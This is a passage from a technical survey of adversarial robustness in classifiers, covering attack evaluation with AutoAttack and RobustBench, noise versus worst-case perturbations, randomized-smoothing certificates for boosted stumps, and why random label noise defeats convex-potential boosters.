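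AutoAttack applies some of these rules automatically. It combines four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs. It is a useful minimum standard, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

The attacks also need checking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024) tested a defence that combines the internal layers of one network at several noisy resolutions. An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large. After fixing the bug, they still reduced the defence's accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Randomness and the way the defence combined its layers had masked the gradients.

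Zhang and colleagues tested the boosted ensembles only with 20-step PGD, although they used AutoAttack, a stricter test, on single networks trained with their loss. For four standard ways of training a single network, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points. For a fifth, GAIR, it fell from 59.0% to 44.0%. The boosted ensemble's lead of 2.1 points over the ResNet-152 is about as large as the differences among the first four drops, so a stronger attack could reduce or reverse it. There is better evidence for the new loss alone, which raised a larger network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.1% to 52.1%.

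### Recent ensembles and RobustBench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning from Peers* that the images on which an ensemble's members disagree lie close to its decision boundary and strongly affect its robustness. Their method gives these images more weight when it adversarially trains the other members. Like boosting, it emphasizes hard examples, but it identifies them by disagreement between networks instead of by the mistakes of a finished ensemble.

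Simply combining models still gives unreliable results. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) used adversarial examples made for other models to test three ways of combining models that detect network intrusions. The ensembles' balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, averaged 0.87. Some individual models did better, including LightGBM, which is itself a boosted ensemble of trees.

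RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers, especially where AutoAttack suggests that a model's robustness is overstated. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard at ε = 8/255, the newest from 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.4%. The most robust was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a single very large network rather than a boosted ensemble, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

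Some ensembles do appear on the leaderboard, but they combine models for a different purpose. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) lists three: Adv-SS Ensemble, MixedNUTS and AdaSmooth. None of them is boosted. The paper says such methods aim to raise clean accuracy while keeping robustness. MixedNUTS, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 models, at about 95.2%, according to Bunzel.

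The leading network's robust accuracy is about 21 points higher than MRBoost.NN's, and the real gap is probably larger because MRBoost.NN was tested against a weaker attack. This comparison provides little evidence about boosting itself, because the networks differ so much in size.

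## Random noise, wrong labels and worst-case perturbations compared

Random noise and worst-case perturbations both change a classifier's inputs, but only worst-case perturbations are chosen to cause errors. Wrong labels corrupt the training data while leaving the inputs unchanged. Resistance to one of these disturbances sometimes brings resistance to another. For noise and worst-case perturbations, the relationship depends mainly on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary.

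### The nearest error of a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier answers correctly at x, and x lies at distance D from its boundary. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when that number exceeds D, so its error rate μ under noise is

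μ = Φ(−D/σ), or equivalently D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

This formula does not depend on the number of features n, but the length of the noise does. It is typically σ√n, or about 55σ for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.1, random noise moves the image by about 5.5 and causes an error once in 100 tries, while an adversary needs to move it by only 0.23 to cause one. The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls, reaching only 4.75σ at one error in a million.

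The vote of 100 stumps from an earlier section shows a similar gap under the maximum norm. In that vote, 70 stumps were right, and an adversary with ε = 0.15 could flip 21 of them and reverse the result. Uniform random noise between −0.15 and 0.15 crosses those 21 thresholds with an average probability of one quarter, so it flips only about five of the stumps. If the thresholds of the wrong stumps are spread the same way, noise also corrects about two of those, and the vote stays near 67 to 33.

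### Random directions and random subspaces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured how far an input must move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes. In n dimensions, a random direction points only slightly towards the decision boundary, so a step of length 1 typically brings the input closer by about 1/√n. The input therefore has to move about √n times as far as it would with the smallest adversarial perturbation.

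They also studied an adversary who may choose the worst perturbation, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required distance is then about

D √(n/m)

An adversary who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one that would work with control of all of them. In large photographs, where √n is about 400, a perturbation of that length can still be invisible.

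These results hold up to constant factors for linear classifiers. For other classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues require the boundary to be nearly flat near the input. They tested the formula on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of n. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. They also changed a network's answer by adding the faint words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to an image.

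The evidence is weaker for fully random noise, where m = 1. The table of tests stops at m = n/100, and the proof's flatness condition becomes very strict below that. With 3,072 features and m = 1, the boundary must be flatter than a sphere whose radius is 600,000 times the input's distance from the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues examined the curvature only in two-dimensional slices, and these slices suggested that the condition held down to about m = n/1,000.

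*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including rounding of feature values and noise that affects only a few features.

### Whether errors in noise explain adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Image classifiers make mistakes on images with added Gaussian noise, and a flat decision boundary that produces mistakes at the observed rate must pass close to the original image.

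To test this, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, it was about as far away as the linear formula predicts. This held for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

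PGD can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled a panda photograph "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies with noise at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

A second argument works for errors of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible.

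However, this theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the image itself. Consider a classifier that errs only at points more than 5.7 from one particular CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise vectors are longer than 5.7, so this classifier has the same error rate in noise as the linear one above. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the image and about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the image itself has no adversarial example within 5.7. Errors in noise therefore imply adversarial examples close to the original image only if the decision boundary is roughly flat, and the evidence for flatness comes from experiments on particular networks.

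Ford and colleagues report an exception on MNIST. An adversarially trained network, which had learned to round pixels towards black or white, resisted small changes under the maximum norm but did worse than an ordinary network in noise. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%, respectively. Gaussian noise of this strength shifts about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3, which takes the image outside the usual perturbation set for MNIST. Robustness over U(x) guarantees accuracy only for noise that stays inside U(x).

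### Training against one disturbance and testing on another

Ford and colleagues also compared the networks on a standard set of image corruptions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
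| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training helped against noise that the networks had never trained on. Noise training gave some protection against attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Both made the networks worse at handling fog and low contrast, which change the whole image smoothly.

Robustness to noise also generalises poorly. A network trained on noisy images (σ = 0.15) correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap for adversarial training.

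Testing in noise takes little compute and can expose some false defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that relied on masking gradients and were broken by later attacks, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the MNIST network would fail the same test despite being robust under the maximum norm, so a poor result in noise is a reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove that it has failed.

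### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing uses noise to build a classifier with a worst-case guarantee. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Like boosting, g takes a majority vote, but all the votes come from f, one for each noisy copy.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. Suppose there are two labels and f gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. The adversary moves x by a vector δ, which also shifts the centre of the noise by δ.

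A's share can fall furthest under the worst f that is consistent with p. This f gives the other label to a share 1 − p of the copies, chosen so that the move makes them as likely as possible. A move by δ raises the probability of points that lie far in the direction of δ and lowers the probability of points on the opposite side, so the worst f gives the other label to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

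The distance from x to this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p). The move brings the input closer to it by the length of δ, so the new share of A is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )

This stays above one half as long as

|δ| < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 99%, R is 2.33σ. This is the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier, while for the smoothed version of any other classifier, the answer cannot change within this distance. With more than two labels, R is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the two most common labels.

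The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to neural networks of any size. To make p large, Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on images with added Gaussian noise. This training is an average-case problem with one fixed noise distribution, so it does not need the adaptively weighted perturbations described earlier. The vote at prediction time provides the worst-case guarantee, which holds for g but not for f.

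### The cost and strength of the certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, allowing a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the statistical bound certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise this to about 4.3σ.

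Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no label had a clear enough lead. An adversary can also force it to abstain by perturbing an image, even within the certified radius, until two labels are almost tied.

The 2019 results on 500 ImageNet images, using the best noise level for each radius, were:

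| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value from black to white, or 100 values by 25 brightness steps each. More noise allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

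The guarantee is weak when an adversary can change every pixel. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each can change by up to ε, the perturbation can be up to about 388ε long. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees safety only up to ε = 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. Tests of adversarial training commonly allow changes of 4 or 8 brightness steps.

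### Exact smoothing for boosted stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows that sampling is unnecessary for stumps, because the vote over all noisy copies can be calculated directly. Each stump uses one feature, and the noise in each feature is independent, so when stumps are grouped by feature, the groups' total outputs are independent of each other. The algorithm adds one group at a time and tracks the probability of every possible total.

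For example, suppose three stumps with equal votes read different features, and under noise they are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After the first two stumps, the probabilities of zero, one and two correct votes are 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. Adding the third gives

P(two correct) = 0.26 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.398

P(three correct) = 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504

The majority is right on 90.2% of noisy copies, so the certified radius is about 1.29σ.

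The number of combinations of the stumps' answers grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of different totals does not if the stumps' outputs lie on a fixed grid. With a grid of 100 steps between 0 and 1, certifying about 2,000 MNIST images of 2s and 6s took 1.2 seconds for more than 500 stumps. The certificates are calculated exactly, so there is no chance of a statistical error.

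The exact robust loss for stumps relies on the maximum norm, and Wang and colleagues showed that finding the exact worst case is NP-complete under other limits on the perturbation. Smoothing avoids that problem because it certifies a smoothed version of the classifier, not the original, though the certified radius may be smaller than the true one.

The stumps must work on noisy inputs. The training method calculates the probability that each example, with noise added, falls on either side of a threshold, then uses these probabilities to choose the threshold and outputs, without drawing noisy copies. On the breast cancer data with σ = 1, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 100% with this method and 26.3% when the stumps were trained on clean data.

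The method can also combine certificates for numerical features with certificates for categories, such as a person's occupation. It works out which changes of category would lower the score most and subtracts their effect. On the Adult dataset, a model using only numerical features had a balanced certified accuracy of 27.4% at a radius of 0.75. Adding the categorical features raised this to 63.3% if the adversary did not change them, and to 47.4% if the adversary could change any one of them.

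### Boosting for larger certificates

Horváth and colleagues developed two ways to boost smoothed stumps. The first adapts gradient boosting. To certify a radius equal to σ, the ensemble has to be right on at least 84% of noisy copies, so its score at the worst 16th percentile matters more than its typical score. Each new stump therefore fits the difference between the true label and the score at that percentile.

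The second adapts AdaBoost, using whole smoothed ensembles as its members. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples that the current vote cannot certify at the target radius. This is close to boosting on robust error, except that it uses a certificate instead of an attack. Suppose three members have 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote and certify the same answer at radii of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The second and third members together hold 60% of the vote, so no perturbation shorter than 0.6 can change the result.

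The table gives certified accuracy when the perturbation has a limited Euclidean length.

| Task | Radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed, independent stumps | Smoothed, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | not reported | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
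| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Most of the improvement over the earlier method came before any boosting. Boosting then added between 0 and 7.3 percentage points, or between 0.2 and 4.0 points when the limit applied to the sum of all changes. The boosted results come from the gradient version on the two medical tasks and from the AdaBoost version on images, so the table does not show which version works better.

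The method does not cover arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, because a tree that uses several features breaks the independence between groups. Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since earlier work found such ensembles less robust than stumps under these limits.

### Why wrong labels mislead convex boosters

Smoothing can also address corrupted training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to labels that an adversary has flipped. Boosting can fail even when labels are flipped at random. β-URoBoost labels its own training data, so it also trains on some wrong labels, though the errors need not be random.

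AdaBoost and many related algorithms minimise the average of a convex potential, which *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) describes as a smooth, convex function of the margin yf(x) that never increases as the margin grows. AdaBoost uses exp(−yf(x)), and its variant LogitBoost uses ln(1 + exp(−yf(x))). Both potentials keep rising as an example becomes more badly misclassified, but LogitBoost's rises at a roughly constant rate, which limits the weight of any one example, while AdaBoost's weights have no limit.

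*Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves that for every convex potential booster and every noise rate above zero, there is a dataset that the booster learns easily with correct labels but on which random label noise reduces its accuracy to no better than one half. Stopping early or limiting the total size of the votes does not prevent this failure.

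*A more robust boosting algorithm* describes a version with 21 features, each +1 or −1. Every base classifier reads one feature and returns its value. The data come from three groups:

| Group | Share of data | Features that match the label | Matches minus mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin examples | 1/4 | All 21 | 21 |
| Pullers | 1/4 | The first 11 | 1 |
| Penalizers | 1/2 | 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 | 1 |

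A vote that gives all the features equal weight is always right. When 10% of the labels are flipped at random, this equal vote is still the best classifier, but it no longer has the lowest AdaBoost loss. If every feature has weight a, each flipped large-margin example has a loss of exp(21a), so a has to stay small. The lowest loss the equal vote can reach is about 0.867, at a = 0.06.

A different vote gives each of the first 11 features a weight of 0.1 and ignores the other ten. It misclassifies all the penalizers, which make up half of the clean data, but its average loss is only about 0.843. Minimising the loss therefore favours a much worse classifier. The fault already appears in the training error, so overfitting is not the cause.

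In experiments with 800 training examples, AdaBoost had an error of 24.3% and LogitBoost 22.6%, measured against the correct labels. Both algorithms classified the penalizers almost at random.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, dispute the usual interpretation of the theorem. They attribute the failure to the restriction to linear separators (here, weighted votes over fixed base classifiers) rather than to the convex loss or the algorithm. This is compatible with the theorem, and Long and Servedio themselves point to boosters based on branching programs that provably tolerate random label noise. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes later papers that cite the theorem, some of them as evidence against convex losses in general. AdaBoost over stumps is still a weighted vote, so it remains vulnerable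 even under this better explanation.

### Giving up on hopeless examples

Freund's alternatives use a non-convex potential. The first, boost-by-majority, fixes the number of rounds in advance. Late in the run, an example far on the wrong side is unlikely to end up correctly classified, so the algorithm reduces its weight and accepts it as an error. *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) introduces BrownBoost, which also gives larger votes to more accurate classifiers. Instead of fixing the number of rounds, BrownBoost advances a clock by a varying amount each round and stops at a limit that depends on the permitted training error. As the permitted error approaches zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

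Robustboost tries to reduce the number of examples with a margin below some target θ, rather than the number of mistakes. Its weights follow a bell-shaped curve, so examples that are very wrong or safely right count for little. On the problem with 21 features, its error against the correct labels was 5.5% with θ = 0 and 0.9% with θ = 0.2.

On a second artificial problem, an example is positive if its first five features add up to at least 2.5. The errors of boosted stumps against the correct labels were:

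| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | Robustboost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 6.5% |

Freund tested only artificial data. *Boosting in the presence of label noise* (2013) calls the results promising, but notes that the method is more complicated and adds a parameter the user must tune. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) provides experimental support for BrownBoost and a way to tune its parameters automatically.

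Results on real data are less encouraging. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) compares boosting methods on datasets such as Titanic passenger records and credit records. In one set of results with noisy labels, the error rates of Robustboost and AdaBoost differed by at most two percentage points on all eight datasets. Robustboost's large advantage on the 21-feature problem may therefore depend on that problem's unusual structure.

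### When one perturbed input carries two labels

Robust boosting may face something like label noise even if every training label is correct. If two examples with different labels can both be perturbed into the same input z, the list of pairs used for boosting contains z with both labels.

For the four points on a line at ε = 0.15, this happens at every input between 0.55 and 0.6. The comparison with label noise is an inference from how the algorithms work, not a result from the papers above.

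If AdaBoost's vote has a score of f at z, the two copies of z have weights of exp(−f) and exp(f) before rescaling. These add up to at least 2 for any f, while the weights of the other pairs can shrink towards zero. With 1,000 other pairs, the two copies hold at least half of the total weight once the average weight of the others falls to 0.002. Every classifier is wrong on one of the copies, so as the weight concentrates on them, the lowest possible error approaches one half and boosting stops making progress.

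The analogy has limits. With random label noise, each input still has a correct label, and a classifier that fits the clean data remains the best one. At z, however, any label a classifier gives is a robust mistake on one of the two examples, so a richer class of classifiers cannot help, although it could remove the failure that Long and Servedio found.

A non-convex potential might still limit the damage. AdaBoost's loss at z is lowest when the vote is tied. A potential that levels off for badly wrong examples reduces the penalty for choosing one label, giving up on the other copy and continuing with the rest of the list. But Robustboost would give up on single pairs, while robust error counts whole examples, so once the vote is wrong at one perturbation of an example, getting the others right no longer reduces the error. The fixed weight per example used by Feige and colleagues, and the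 agnostic reduction that sets whole examples aside, match robust error more closely.

One could test the comparison with label noise by training AdaBoost and Robustboost on the same perturbed data while increasing the perturbation radius. If the comparison holds, any advantage Robustboost has over AdaBoost on correctly labelled data should grow once perturbation sets with different labels begin to overlap.
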